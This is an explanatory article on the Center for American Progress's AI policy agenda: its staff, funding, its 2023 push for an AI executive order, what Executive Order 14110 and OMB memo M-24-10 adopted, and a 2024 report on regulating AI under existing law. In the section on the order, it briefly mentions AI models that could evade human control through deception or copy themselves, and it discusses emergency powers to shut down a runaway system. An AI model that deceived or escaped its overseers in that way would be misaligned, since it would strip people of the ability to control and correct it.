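# The Center for American Progress and Its Agenda for AI Regulation and Executive Action

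## What the Center for American Progress is and who does its AI work

The Center for American Progress (CAP) is a progressive think tank in Washington, D.C. John Podesta, a former chief of staff to President Bill Clinton, founded it in October 2003 as a Democratic counterweight to conservative institutes such as the Heritage Foundation. It publishes on most areas of domestic and foreign policy, and it came to artificial intelligence fairly late. Since 2023 it has argued that Congress should pass laws on AI, but that the president and federal agencies should act without waiting for Congress, because existing laws already give them a good deal of power over the technology. The best-known tool is the executive order, a written instruction from the president to federal agencies.

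CAP favored executive action before it took an interest in AI, and its AI proposals continue that approach. In November 2010, shortly after Democrats lost the House of Representatives, it published a long list of things President Barack Obama could do without new legislation.

### A research institute and an advocacy arm

CAP consists of two organizations. The think tank is a 501(c)(3) charity, so donors can deduct their gifts from their taxes, but it may do only limited lobbying and may not support or oppose candidates for office. The Center for American Progress Action Fund (CAP Action) is a 501(c)(4) "social welfare" organization. Gifts to it are not deductible, but it may lobby without limit and take part in elections as long as that is not its main activity.

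The think tank does most of the AI work, publishing reports and submitting formal comments to agencies. The advocacy arm, the Center for American Progress Action Fund, is freer to name opponents. One of the two reports on its *Artificial Intelligence* page attacks House Republicans for a vote that would have stopped states and localities from restricting AI data centers. Adam Conner, who wrote it, also runs the think tank's technology team.

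That overlap is typical of the two organizations, which keep separate accounts but share an address and many staff. CAP Action's 2023 tax return, on GuideStar, lists 244 employees, but its salaries that year came to about $4.5 million, or roughly $18,000 per employee, so most of them presumably drew the bulk of their pay from the think tank. The Center for American Progress Action Fund's *Our Supporters 2022* also lists CAP among the donors of $1 million or more.

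CAP took in $37.4 million in 2024 and spent $48.3 million. Its revenue has been shrinking. Ballotpedia's *Center for American Progress* entry lists revenue of $50.5 million in 2021 and $40.4 million in 2022, with spending close to $50 million in both years. CAP Action's revenue has been higher in presidential election years. According to ProPublica's *Center For American Progress Action Fund* data, it raised $27.3 million in 2020, between $9 million and $13 million in each of the next three years, and $22.4 million in 2024, when it spent $20.6 million.

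### The technology policy team

CAP had no technology team until Neera Tanden, its president from 2011 to 2021, created one under Conner. When CAP announced his appointment, Tanden cited weak consumer protection, the industry's influence over democracy, and radicalization on online platforms. Those are mostly social media problems, and Conner's background fits them. According to his Center for American Progress Action Fund biography, he founded Facebook's Washington office in 2007 and spent seven years on the company's privacy and public policy team. He then became a vice president of Brigade, a civic engagement platform that Sean Parker co-founded, and later the first Washington employee of Slack, the workplace messaging company. Tanden presented this history as a qualification for reforming the industry.

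Megan Shahi, the team's director of technology policy, also came from the platforms. She held senior policy jobs at Facebook, Instagram and Twitter (now X), and has also worked at the White House Domestic Policy Council and the Treasury, according to Georgetown University's *Megan Shahi* profile. Nicole Alvarez is the other regular author. She co-wrote CAP's February 2024 report on generative AI with Shahi, Conner and Sydney Bryant, and in September 2026 she and Conner published a critique of the SANDBOX Act, a Senate bill that would let AI companies apply for waivers from federal rules.

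Two fellows brought more senior government experience. Alondra Nelson, a sociologist, joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy in 2021 and ran it in an acting capacity for much of 2022. She led the work on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a nonbinding White House document from October 2022 that sets five principles for automated systems. She left the government in February 2023. She speaks as a distinguished senior fellow in the Center for American Progress' *STATEMENT* on a bipartisan House report on AI in December 2024. CAP's proposals draw heavily on the Blueprint, so the think tank has been asking the government to apply a document that one of its fellows led the work on while in office.

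Zoë Baird, a senior fellow, was senior counselor for technology to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, whose department includes the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes voluntary guidance on AI risk. Before that, she was chief executive of the Markle Foundation, which works on technology and national security. The foundation gave the Center for American Progress between $100,000 and $499,999 in an earlier year, according to one of the center's donor lists. In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, Baird (2026) urged Congress to set up a commission that would make its first report within six months.

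By autumn 2026, the technology team was no longer the only group at the Center for American Progress working on AI. The center's list of AI publications for September and October includes work by specialists on China, labor, military affairs and economics. Jared Bernstein, who chaired President Joe Biden's Council of Economic Advisers, wrote with Shahi and Baird about companies' use of personal data to set individual prices. Conner wrote with two foreign policy colleagues, Damian Murphy and Jonathan Fritz, about possible agreements between the United States and China on the most advanced AI systems.

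### Between CAP and the White House

Podesta worked on technology policy in the Clinton White House, where he was staff secretary from 1993 to 1995 and also advised on government information, privacy and telecommunications security. He ran CAP until 2011 and then chaired its board. In January 2014 he joined Obama's White House as counselor, and Obama almost immediately put him in charge of a 90-day review of "big data", the large-scale collection and analysis of personal information.

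The review's report, published in May 2014, warned that automated analysis of data could undercut civil rights protections in housing, credit and employment. It recommended that the government's civil rights and consumer protection agencies build enough technical expertise to detect discriminatory outcomes and investigate them under existing law. CAP's AI agenda a decade later rests on much the same idea.

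Podesta left the White House in February 2015 to chair Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign. He later sat on CAP Action's board until September 2022, when Biden appointed him to oversee clean energy spending. He later became the administration's senior climate diplomat and stayed until January 2025. His work there did not involve AI. He is now CAP's chair and counselor.

Neera Tanden's White House work may have involved AI policy. Biden nominated her in 2020 to direct the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies spend money and buy technology, but the nomination failed in the Senate in March 2021. She joined the White House that May as a senior adviser, became staff secretary in October 2021, and took over the Domestic Policy Council in May 2023. She held that job, one of the top policy posts in the White House, when Biden signed Executive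 Order 14110, his main order on AI, on October 30, 2023. She returned to CAP as president in February 2025.

In between, Patrick Gaspard, who had been Obama's ambassador to South Africa and then head of George Soros's Open Society Foundations, became CAP's president in 2021. He led CAP during its 2023 campaign for an executive order and its 2024 report on existing law. ProPublica lists Ron Klain as a director of CAP Action, CAP's advocacy arm, until 2020. He became Biden's chief of staff in January 2021.

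Former CAP staff also took Biden administration jobs well below the top level. InfluenceWatch, a site run by the conservative Capital Research Center, cites press counts showing that the administration hired at least 70 of them in 2021 and 2022. The site is hostile to CAP, but the number fits the group's reputation. *Politico* in 2021 called it the most influential think tank of the Biden era. These hires make it harder to tell what CAP changed. An administration with so many CAP alumni would hear CAP's ideas quickly, but it would also come up with many of the same ideas on its own. A match between a CAP proposal and a Biden policy is therefore weaker evidence of influence than it would be for an outside group.

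### Funding and independence

For years CAP published the names of supporters who gave $5,000 or more, grouped into broad ranges by donation size. The table compares the technology donors on CAP's lists for 2019 and 2021.

| Donor | 2019 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Google, Microsoft (each) | $100,000–$499,999 | $100,000–$499,999 |
| Facebook | $100,000–$499,999 | not listed |
| Apple | $5,000–$49,999 | $5,000–$49,999 |
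| Uber, Lyft (each) | $5,000–$49,999 | not listed |
| Samsung, ServiceNow (each) | not listed | $5,000–$49,999 |
| Sam Bankman-Fried | not listed | $100,000–$499,999 |
| Luminate | not listed | $100,000–$499,999 |

These sums are small beside CAP's budget. Amazon, Google and Microsoft together gave between $300,000 and $1.5 million in 2021, at most 3% of CAP's revenue that year. All corporate donors combined gave less than 4% of that year's contributions. In 2025, according to the Center for American Progress, corporations gave less than 2.2% of contributions, individuals and foundations 95.7%, and labor unions 2.1%. CAP's advocacy arm, the Center for American Progress Action Fund, took no corporate money in 2025, according to its *Our Supporters* page.

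The corporate share understates technology money, though, because people who made fortunes in technology also give personally and through foundations. Bankman-Fried founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which became a large early investor in the AI company Anthropic in 2022; a jury convicted him of fraud the next year. Luminate is a foundation of eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar. Another Omidyar organization, the Omidyar Network Fund, gave CAP $950,000 between 2022 and 2024, according to Grantable's *Center for American Progress*, a compilation of tax filings. The Schmidt Family Foundation, which former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt set up with his wife Wendy, gave $250,000 in 2024 for youth development and leadership. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation gave over $1 million in 2021, but it manages money for many donors, so its name is little help in identifying the source.

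None of the 30 most recent grants that Grantable lists has AI as its stated purpose. The closest is probably the Ford Foundation's *Core support for the Re-imagining the Future of Work* grant, $1 million for June 2024 to May 2026, which Ford files partly under technology.

CAP's critics have mostly focused on issues other than its AI work. During the Obama years, open-government groups complained that an organization so close to the White House did not disclose its donors. Reporters at *The Intercept* traced its ties to the United Arab Emirates, then one of its larger donors, and CAP stopped taking that government's money in January 2019. *The New York Times* reported in February 2020 that CAP had cut a chapter on New York police surveillance of Muslims from a 2015 report. Michael Bloomberg, the mayor at the time of the surveillance, had given CAP grants worth $1.5 million, and Yasmine Taeb,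 who co-wrote the report, said CAP cut the chapter because of concern about how he would react. CAP officials called it an editorial decision, since the report was supposed to be about right-wing groups.

CAP says that its work is independent of donors and that corporate and foreign government donors may not fund specific research. That rule would not have covered the Bloomberg case, where the donor was an individual, and it does not cover most of CAP's money. CAP also used to disclose its donors and promised that companies could not give anonymously. It stopped publishing donors' names in early 2025, saying that the Trump administration was targeting its opponents and that supporters needed protection. It calls the step temporary. The fear is reasonable, but without the names, outsiders can no longer check whether the leading AI companies, or people who made their money from them, are paying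 for any of CAP's work.

No AI-specific conflict of interest is on record, and nobody has published evidence that a donor shaped a CAP position on AI. CAP generally calls for tighter rules on the companies in the table, but this is only limited reassurance because, as Baird wrote, the heads of the major AI developers were themselves calling for regulation by October 2026.

### How a president can act on AI without Congress

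A president has roughly four ways to act on AI without a new law, and some last much longer than others. An executive order binds federal agencies as soon as the president signs it, but it reaches private companies only where the Constitution or an existing law gives the president that power, and any later president can revoke it. An OMB memorandum tells agencies in more detail how to buy and use technology, and a new administration's OMB can replace it just as easily. Biden's OMB issued its main memorandum on agencies' use of AI in March 2024, and Trump's replaced it in April 2025. An agency rule takes longer to make and is harder to undo. The agency must have authority from Congress, publish a draft, take public comments and answer the important ones, which often takes more than a year. The finished rule binds companies with the force of law. Repealing it normally requires the same steps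 and reasons that will survive in court, although Congress can also strike down a recent rule by simple majority if the president agrees. Finally, an agency can enforce existing laws, for instance when the Federal Trade Commission sues a company for deceiving customers about an AI product. A court judgment stays in force after the officials who won it leave, but their successors can drop pending cases and decline to bring new ones.

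The quickest tools are therefore also the easiest to undo. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, less than fifteen months after it was issued.

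## The 2023 call for an executive order and what Biden's order adopted

On April 25, 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, CAP asked President Biden to issue an executive order on AI. He signed one six months later. CAP's case came from Conner (2023), in *The Needed Executive Actions to Address the Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, who argued that the government already had a plan, the nonbinding Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, and that Biden should put it into force. Under the Blueprint's five principles, people should:

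- have protection from unsafe or ineffective systems;
- not face discrimination by algorithms;
- have protection from abusive data practices, and some control over how others use data about them;
- know when an automated system is in use, and understand how it contributed to a result that affects them;
- be able to opt out where appropriate, and reach a person who can quickly fix problems.

### What CAP asked for

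Conner mainly asked that federal agencies apply these principles to their own AI, with plans due in 90 days and implementation by 2024. According to Axios' *Progressives press Biden to issue an AI executive order*, Conner thought the government could "implement and live its values" in its own use of AI. Axios added that lasting rules would need Congress, and Conner said CAP would pursue legislation too.

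He also wanted agencies and their contractors to follow NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in assessing every AI tool they used, and to publish summaries. To bind contractors, he relied on a 1949 law on federal purchasing. This was legally risky because Biden had used the same law to require contractors' employees to be vaccinated against Covid-19, and several courts had blocked that requirement.

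The remaining requests were mostly about preparing the government for AI. A new White House council would coordinate AI policy and draft legislation. Each agency would publish a list of its existing powers over AI and a plan for using them, and every new federal regulation would come with an analysis of how it applied to AI. The administration would write a national plan for job losses. It would also investigate competition in the AI market, including AI developers' dependence on the few companies that dominate cloud computing.

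A month before the report came out, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Conner rejected the idea because a pause was unlikely given competition between companies, would not address the full range of harms, and would achieve little without a plan for what to do next. The first reason assumes a voluntary pause and applies less to one enforced by governments, which the letter also proposed if companies would not stop quickly. CAP has since become more open to slowing frontier development.

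Although Conner rejected a pause, he asked the National Security Council and the White House science office to assess "potentially existential threats", such as runaway artificial general intelligence, and to set out what a president could legally do about them. He gave the example of TikTok, the Chinese-owned app that President Trump tried to ban in 2020 under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets a president restrict transactions after declaring an emergency over a foreign threat. Courts blocked the ban. A president would presumably find it even harder to stop a dangerous AI system built by an American company.

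This was a small part of the report, though, and CAP did not promote it much. CAP's press release, *CAP Report Calls on Biden to Issue Executive Order*, listed it last among the requests and mentioned only a possible "threat to public safety".

### The July comments and the jobs plan

CAP expanded the list on July 7, 2023, in response to the White House science office's request for advice on a national AI strategy. Shahi and Conner (2023) repeated the call for an executive order and added proposals on elections, climate, national security and work. They no longer used the word "existential", but they asked for stronger powers than Conner had in April. They wanted the president to have the technical and legal means to turn off dangerous AI systems, foreign or domestic. They suggested that Congress might require built-in kill switches or let the president temporarily remove a dangerous system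 from interstate commerce. They also wanted legislation to require government approval before companies deployed AI for the highest-risk uses, and a specialized regulator to enforce the rules.

Shahi and Conner also proposed a job guarantee to help workers displaced by AI find employment, along with broader and longer unemployment insurance. They favored limiting layoffs, as European countries do, and changing labor law to make it easier to form a union. They called for a "general monopoly tax" to reduce the largest technology companies' control of AI development, and tax credits for AI that helps workers do their jobs instead of replacing them.

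On August 10, CAP published a revised version of the comments as a brief, *Priorities for a National AI Strategy* (Shahi and Conner, 2023). Its press release, *CAP Urges National AI Strategy to Address Jobs, National Security, Civil Rights*, called on the White House to include a jobs plan with a guarantee in the executive order it was preparing. The release also said that the order should make the Blueprint "binding U.S. law". This overstated both what an order could do and what the comments had called for, which was an order to bind federal agencies and legislation to cover everyone else.

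Biden could not have enacted most of the worker proposals by executive order. A job guarantee, a monopoly tax and new limits on layoffs all need Congress. So does a general system of sectoral bargaining, the subject of an October 2026 CAP report, in which unions and employers negotiate pay and conditions for a whole industry. American unions usually bargain with one employer at a time. The appeal of sectoral bargaining for AI policy is that a company could not undercut its competitors by using AI to lower standards. David Madland, one of CAP's labor specialists, had been promoting the idea since at least 2016, independently of CAP's AI work. The 2023 comments asked only for stronger bargaining rights.

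### What the order and the OMB guidance adopted

Executive Order 14110, reprinted in full in the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* chapter, required OMB to write binding rules for agencies' own use of AI. OMB published a draft two days after Biden signed the order. Its director, Shalanda Young (2024), issued the final version, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, that March as memorandum M-24-10.

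The table compares CAP's main 2023 requests with the order and the memorandum.

| CAP's request | Result | What the order or memorandum did |
|---|---|---|
| Make the Blueprint binding on agencies | In part | Required practices based on it for AI that affects rights or safety |
| Create a White House AI council | Adopted | Created one, with a different chair |
| Assess agency and contractor AI under the NIST framework | In part | Drew some practices from the framework, but only encouraged agencies to use it |
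| Have agencies list and use their existing powers over AI | In part | Gave many agencies specific tasks, but required no general list |
| Analyze how each new regulation applies to AI | Absent | |
| Write a national plan for job losses | In part | Ordered two reports and guidance for employers |
| Create a job guarantee | Absent | |
| Investigate competition in the AI market | In part | Told agencies to promote competition, but ordered no investigation |
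| Assess existential threats and the president's powers to stop them | In part | Ordered work on weapons and security risks, but not on those powers |
| Study how to track advanced models and chips | Adopted, and went further | Required reports from developers and owners of large computing clusters |
| Assess AI's effect on climate goals | Absent | Ordered a report on how AI could improve the electric grid |
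| Limit AI in election administration | Absent | |

Of CAP's requests, the order came closest to adopting the main one. It required minimum practices for government AI that affects people's rights or safety, including some "derived from" the Blueprint and the NIST framework. Under Young's memorandum, agencies had until December 1, 2024 to follow the practices or stop using the AI. They had to assess each system's risks, test it in realistic conditions and have someone who had not developed it review the results. For AI that affects rights, they also had to check whether it worked significantly better for some demographic groups than others, tell people when it contributed to a decision against them, and offer human review and a way to opt out where practicable.

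That covers four of the Blueprint's five principles fairly well. The memorandum mostly left the other, data privacy, to existing policies. It "encouraged" agencies to draw on the Blueprint itself and on the NIST framework, but did not require them to.

The practices also had large exemptions. They did not apply to intelligence agencies or to AI in national security systems. Elsewhere, an agency's chief AI officer could waive a practice that would increase overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations, and OMB could give an agency up to a year longer to comply. In its response to public comments on the draft, *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), OMB declined to commit to budget penalties for agencies that broke the rules. But it tightened the waivers by requiring agencies to certify them every year and publish a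 summary of each, where the law allowed.

The request on contractors mostly failed. The memorandum covered AI that a company supplied to an agency or ran for the agency, but not AI that a contractor used for its own purposes, such as hiring.

The White House AI Council is the clearest match between Conner's proposals and Biden's order. Conner had suggested that the heads of the domestic policy, economic and science offices lead it together. Biden put all three on the council but made Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff for policy, the chair. The order assigned the council to coordinate policy across agencies and did not mention drafting legislation.

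On jobs, CAP had wanted a plan, but the order called for studies. The Council of Economic Advisers had to report on AI's effects on the labor market. The Labor Department had to assess how well existing programs could support displaced workers and identify ways to strengthen those programs, including possible legislation. It also had to write best practices for employers, which other agencies had to consider encouraging in their programs. This was probably about as much as Biden could do quickly without money from Congress, and it left spending decisions for later.

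The order's competition provisions were weaker than they may appear in the table. The order directed agencies to use their powers to address concentrated control of key inputs, but it could only encourage the Federal Trade Commission, an independent agency, to consider acting. It gave no role to the White House Competition Council, which Conner wanted to investigate the market.

### What the order added

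The order's best-known provision went well beyond what CAP had asked for. It used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defense, to impose reporting requirements on companies developing the most powerful models. These companies had to tell the government about their training plans, their protections against model theft, and their safety test results. Until the Commerce Department set its own threshold, the requirement applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, several times the usual estimate for GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. For models trained mainly on biological data, the threshold was a thousand times lower. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and total computing power.

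To address the same problem, CAP's Conner had asked the Commerce Department to study ways to track advanced models and the hardware that trains them, and mentioned licensing chips and large clusters as one possibility. This was a much smaller step than requiring companies to report, and he did not ask for them to hand over safety test results.

Some of the order's provisions dealt with existential dangers, though it never used the word "existential". Its definition of the models of greatest concern included those that could evade human control through deception. It also required developers to report tests of whether a model might copy itself or spread. The order did not answer Conner's question about whether a president could legally shut down a dangerous American AI system.

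Much of the rest of Biden's order had little to do with CAP's requests. It set up screening of synthetic DNA purchases to make it harder to build biological weapons, made it easier for AI experts to get visas, and started a program to give researchers access to computing power. It also discouraged agencies from broadly banning generative AI. Shahi and Conner had been more cautious, asking for federal guidance before office software made such tools available to government employees by default.

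### How much credit CAP can claim

CAP called for an order early and got much of what it wanted, but this is weak evidence that CAP changed anything, because many others wanted the same things. As Shahi and Conner noted in July 2023, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights had brought together over 63 groups in favor of making the Blueprint binding. Four members of the government's AI advisory committee had argued for basing the committee's work on a framework like the Blueprint, and the full committee had recommended that agencies use the NIST framework or something similar. CAP cited all this to show that its proposals had wide support, but it also means that the White House would have heard them without CAP.

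Part of the work would have happened without CAP. The AI in Government Act of 2020 already required OMB to issue guidance on agencies' use of AI, and OMB was late. On May 4, 2023, nine days after CAP's report, the White House announced that a draft was coming. OMB could hardly have planned the draft in response to the report in so little time. By July, the administration was publicly preparing an executive order, so CAP's August brief came too late to help prompt it, though it could still have affected the details.

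News accounts of how the order was written focus on contributors other than CAP. The Associated Press described months of meetings in which Biden discussed AI with his science advisers, his cabinet, technology executives and civil society groups. In December 2023, *Politico* reported that the RAND Corporation, a research organization that does a lot of national security work, had helped draft the order, including the reporting duties for developers. *Politico* cited a person with knowledge of the drafting and a recording of an internal RAND meeting. The evidence that CAP influenced the order is much weaker. It consists of public proposals, one set of comments among many, and close personal ties to the White House, including a former CAP president who led the Domestic Policy Council.

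OMB received 208 submissions on its draft and made several changes in response, but it did not say whose suggestions it had followed, so the comments do not settle the matter either.

The requests more particular to CAP are a better test of its influence. The job guarantee, the analysis of AI in every new regulation and the task for the Competition Council all failed, while the requests that succeeded mostly had broad support. The AI council is the most likely example of CAP's influence, but presidents often create such councils, and Conner himself pointed to two of Biden's as models. The evidence supports only the limited conclusion that CAP joined others in calling for an order that the White House had its own reasons to issue.

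CAP saw more to do after the order. In June 2024 it published *Taking Further Agency Action on AI*, a survey of powers that agencies had not yet used.

### What survived in 2025

Trump revoked the order in January 2025, ending the White House AI Council and the legal basis for the developer reports. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule in September 2024 to make the reports quarterly but had not finalized it. Three days after the revocation, Trump signed another order directing OMB to revise its AI memoranda.

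The new versions came out in April 2025, and M-25-21 replaced M-24-10. The new memorandum favored rapid adoption of AI more, but it kept more of the Biden rules than one might expect after the revocation. Agencies still had to test "high-impact" AI before using it, assess its effects, monitor it and offer people a way to appeal, and they had a year to comply. The memorandum dropped some of the provisions closest to the Blueprint: the separate duties to look for and reduce algorithmic discrimination, to notify people when AI contributed to a decision against them, and to let them opt out.

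Other parts of the system also continued. The Government Accountability Office (2025), in *Federal Efforts Guided by Requirements and Advisory Groups*, counted 94 government-wide AI requirements in force in July 2025. Agencies still had to have a chief AI officer, publish an AI strategy, and list their uses of AI every year. Trump had introduced the annual listing requirement in 2020, and Congress had since written it into law.

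One of the documents still in force was M-21-06, the first Trump administration's guidance on how agencies should regulate AI in the private sector. In 2023, Conner had asked Biden to replace it. M-24-10 covered only the government's own use of AI, so it did not replace M-21-06, which outlasted it.

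## The 2024 report on regulating AI with existing law

On June 17, 2024, CAP published *Taking Further Agency Action on AI* with Governing for Impact (GFI), a group that designs regulations and develops the legal arguments for them. The report shifts CAP's focus from the government's own AI to AI used by banks, employers, landlords and schools. It makes more than 80 recommendations based on existing statutory authority, the powers that current laws give agencies or the president.

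CAP and GFI wanted Congress to legislate on AI, but they started from the view that it would not pass a comprehensive law soon. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had held closed-door forums on AI with senators and outside experts in 2023. These led to a white paper in May 2024, but Schumer left the writing of bills to the Senate's committees. The House had only announced an AI task force that February. Congress had still not passed a comprehensive AI law when its term ended in January 2025.

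They also wanted to give the government a fuller picture of its own powers over AI. In 2019, President Trump told agencies to review their authority over AI, and in November 2020 OMB's M-21-06 required them to list it. Only the Department of Health and Human Services appears to have answered in detail. A Stanford analysis that CAP and GFI cite found that 88% of agencies published no list. In 2023, Conner asked Biden to order similar lists, without success, so CAP and GFI began compiling their own, using the health department's answer as a model.

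They chose a sample of agencies and left out the Federal Trade Commission and the Commerce Department, which they thought were already making good progress. The five chapters cover the White House, the Labor Department, the Education Department, the housing regulators and nine financial bodies. Each chapter describes the risks of AI in the agency's field and what the agency has done so far, then goes through the relevant laws and suggests ways to use them.

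Most of the suggestions are tentative ones that agencies "could consider", and CAP and GFI warned that some might not be worth pursuing. The language was bolder in the press release, *CAP and GFI Detail Untapped Executive Authority To Regulate AI*, where GFI's executive director, Rachael Klarman, called the report a blueprint for "swift and far-reaching actions".

### Two recommendations in detail

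The Labor Department enforces the Fair Labor Standards Act, which sets the federal minimum wage and overtime pay. The act requires employers to keep records of wages, hours and working conditions, and to report them as the department's regulations require. In the *Department of Labor* chapter, CAP and GFI proposed that the department use this power to cover software that sets pay or schedules. Employers would have to keep records showing how the software calculated a worker's pay, and send periodic reports to the department's Wage and Hour Division.

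The rule is meant to address pay that workers cannot predict or check. If an algorithm keeps changing the pay for similar work, a worker may not be able to spot a mistake or notice that the total has fallen below the minimum wage, but an investigator with the records could.

This proposal's weakness is that the act covers employees but not independent contractors, as CAP and GFI acknowledge. They rely on research by Veena Dubal, a law professor known for her work on ride-hailing drivers, whom the companies generally treat as contractors. The rule would therefore miss many of the workers with the least predictable pay unless the department also got them classified as employees. In the early 2010s, the department considered a similar rule that would have required employers to tell workers how their pay was calculated, but never proposed it.

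The example from finance is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which prohibits discrimination in lending and requires lenders to give rejected applicants a reason. It also lets the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) write rules to carry out the act's purposes. The bureau's guidance had already warned lenders not to use algorithms so complex that the lenders could not give specific and accurate reasons. In *Financial Regulatory Agencies*, Phillips and Conner wanted a rule that would also prohibit lenders from using other companies' credit scores or models if they were built with AI that nobody can explain. Lenders would also have to review their own systems periodically for discrimination and let the bureau's examiners see the source code.

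Without such a rule, a lender could reject someone because of a purchased score without really knowing why the score was low. The applicant could not correct an error, and neither the applicant nor the lender would notice if the model was penalizing people for something closely linked to race.

It is hard to decide what counts as explainable. Phillips and Conner wanted explanations that both experts and ordinary people could follow, but they also quote OMB's view that exact explanations of AI decisions may not be technically feasible. A strict standard could rule out most complex models, including some that predict repayment more accurately. If the standard is loose, it would allow plausible explanations that do not match how the model works.

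### What the White House could do

In the chapter on *The White House*, CAP and GFI proposed attaching conditions to federal money. Companies with federal contracts employ about a fifth of American workers. Under the 1949 purchasing law that Conner had relied on in 2023, the government could require these companies to test and monitor the AI they use to manage staff, and to tell workers when they are subject to it. These requirements would cover contractors' own AI, little of which M-24-10 had covered. CAP and GFI also wanted purchasing standards that would keep agencies from becoming dependent on a single AI company.

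The report argued that an AI rule would differ from Biden's vaccine requirement for contractors, which courts had ruled against, because it would regulate employers, while one appeals court had objected that the vaccine requirement regulated employees' conduct. The distinction is reasonable, but courts disagree more generally about the underlying law, which Biden also used to set a $15 minimum wage for contractors' workers. One appeals court had upheld the wage rule before the report came out. Another ruled against it in November 2024, and a third ruled for it the following February. Whether an AI rule survived might therefore have depended on where its opponents sued.

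OMB could ask agencies to consider AI risks when they judge grant and loan applications, and to require recipients to follow practices like those in M-24-10. This would work only where the law authorizing a grant allows such conditions.

Biden's order had used the Defense Production Act to make developers report on future models. The act lets the president demand records and inspect property for national defense, which it defines to include protecting critical infrastructure. CAP and GFI thought a president could therefore demand information about models already on the market, and could ask for more than the order did. These powers would help the government find out that a model was dangerous but would not let it stop the model.

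In 2023, Conner asked what a president could legally do about a dangerous AI system. CAP and GFI suggest a possible answer in emergency powers, including IEEPA. IEEPA lets a president "investigate, regulate, or prohibit" many international transactions, but only to address an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes in whole or substantial part from outside the United States. A threat from an American model would seem not to meet the foreign-source requirement, but advanced models are trained and run largely on chips made abroad. If that satisfies the requirement, a president might be able to block transactions or payments related to a "run away or dangerous" model, even one that an American company developed and used at home.

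CAP and GFI did not claim that it is enough. They proposed that the National Security Council study the question as part of an emergency plan. Their fact sheet, *Recommendations for the White House To Take Further Action on AI*, sets out several safeguards. The plan should:

- define in advance what would trigger emergency action;
- include a process for notifying Congress and the public of any response.

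The White House could also ask the Justice Department to publish an opinion on whether the plan is legal, and should share the plan with Congress and the public where possible.

The chip argument looks weak. If a model trained in California becomes dangerous, the factory that made its chips is not obviously the source of the threat. The same reasoning would let a president treat almost any American product with foreign electronics as a foreign danger. IEEPA also exempts "informational materials", and a developer could argue that a model qualifies. Judges blocked the TikTok ban partly because of this exemption. In February 2026, the Supreme Court ruled that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. The ruling did not affect the power to block transactions, but it suggests that the Court would be skeptical of another novel use. Even a valid order might not be enough, because cutting off a company's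 payments does not shut down a model running on the company's own servers.

The chapter lists other emergency powers, such as a Communications Act provision that lets the president close radio stations and might extend to smartphones. It also mentions the president's constitutional power to act without Congress to prevent imminent loss of life. That power might be a better basis for stopping an AI system during a catastrophe, but it would be hard to use as a precaution.

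### The end of Chevron deference

CAP and GFI said that they had not analyzed the litigation risk of each recommendation. That omission became more serious on June 28, 2024, eleven days after they published the report, when the Supreme Court ruled in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* that courts may not defer to an agency's interpretation of a law just because the law is ambiguous.

Since its *Chevron* decision in 1984, the Court had told judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, even if they would have read it differently. *Loper Bright*, a case about whether herring fishermen had to pay for federal observers on their boats, ended this rule. Judges now have to decide for themselves what a law means. They can still find an agency's view persuasive, and Congress can still expressly leave a decision to an agency. When Congress does so, the court checks that the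 agency stayed within its authority and gave good reasons.

The recommendations most at risk are those that stretch an old definition to cover something new. For instance, the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act requires 60 days' notice of a mass layoff at a "single site of employment". CAP and GFI suggested treating everyone managed by the same or a similar algorithm as working at one site. Under *Chevron*, the Labor Department could have argued that the phrase is unclear for remote workers and that its reading was reasonable. Now it would have to persuade a judge that workers in different places count as working at a single site because the same or similar software manages them.

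| Recommendation | Legal basis | Risk after *Loper Bright* |
|---|---|---|
| Require records of pay set by software | Law tells the department to prescribe the records | Fairly low |
| Ban credit scores from unexplainable AI | Broad power to write rules that carry out the act | Medium |
| Regulate workplace surveillance companies as credit reporting agencies | New reading of a definition from 1970 | High |
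| Treat workers under one algorithm as one site | New reading of "single site of employment" | High |
| Investigate employers that use pay software | Express power to investigate | Low |

The White House proposals depended less on *Chevron*, because that decision was about agencies interpreting the laws they administer. Their main obstacle was the major questions doctrine, under which courts require clear permission from Congress before the executive branch makes decisions of great economic and political importance.

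CAP and GFI had expected the ruling. They wrote in the report that, if *Chevron* fell, it would be "more important than ever" to base proposals on close analysis of statutes. This is true, but they mostly explained why a law might allow a proposal and did not work through how an opponent would challenge it. After the ruling, on August 12, they sent the Treasury a comment repeating the report's financial recommendations. The summary, *CAP and GFI Comment Recommends Federal Agencies Use Existing Authority*, says that agencies "cannot and should not wait" and does not mention *Loper Bright*.

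The decision also limits deregulation. An agency that wants to read a consumer protection law narrowly no longer gets deference either.

### Is existing law enough?

CAP treats existing powers as a partial substitute for legislation. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is more enthusiastic about using them, arguing in *Governing AI with Existing Authorities* that this is the most effective approach to AI safety, at least in the near term. CSET also sets out a process for finding the relevant powers and identifying areas that need new laws or rules.

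Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, agrees that consumer protection, civil rights and product liability laws already apply to AI, but he reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He argues that the government should enforce those laws when someone gets hurt and avoid writing new rules in advance.

Part of the disagreement is about what "existing law" means. Thierer mostly means duties that companies already have, while CAP mostly means powers that agencies can use to create new ones, such as keeping records, commissioning audits or having a person review an AI decision. Someone could therefore agree that algorithmic discrimination is already illegal and still oppose nearly every rule in CAP's report.

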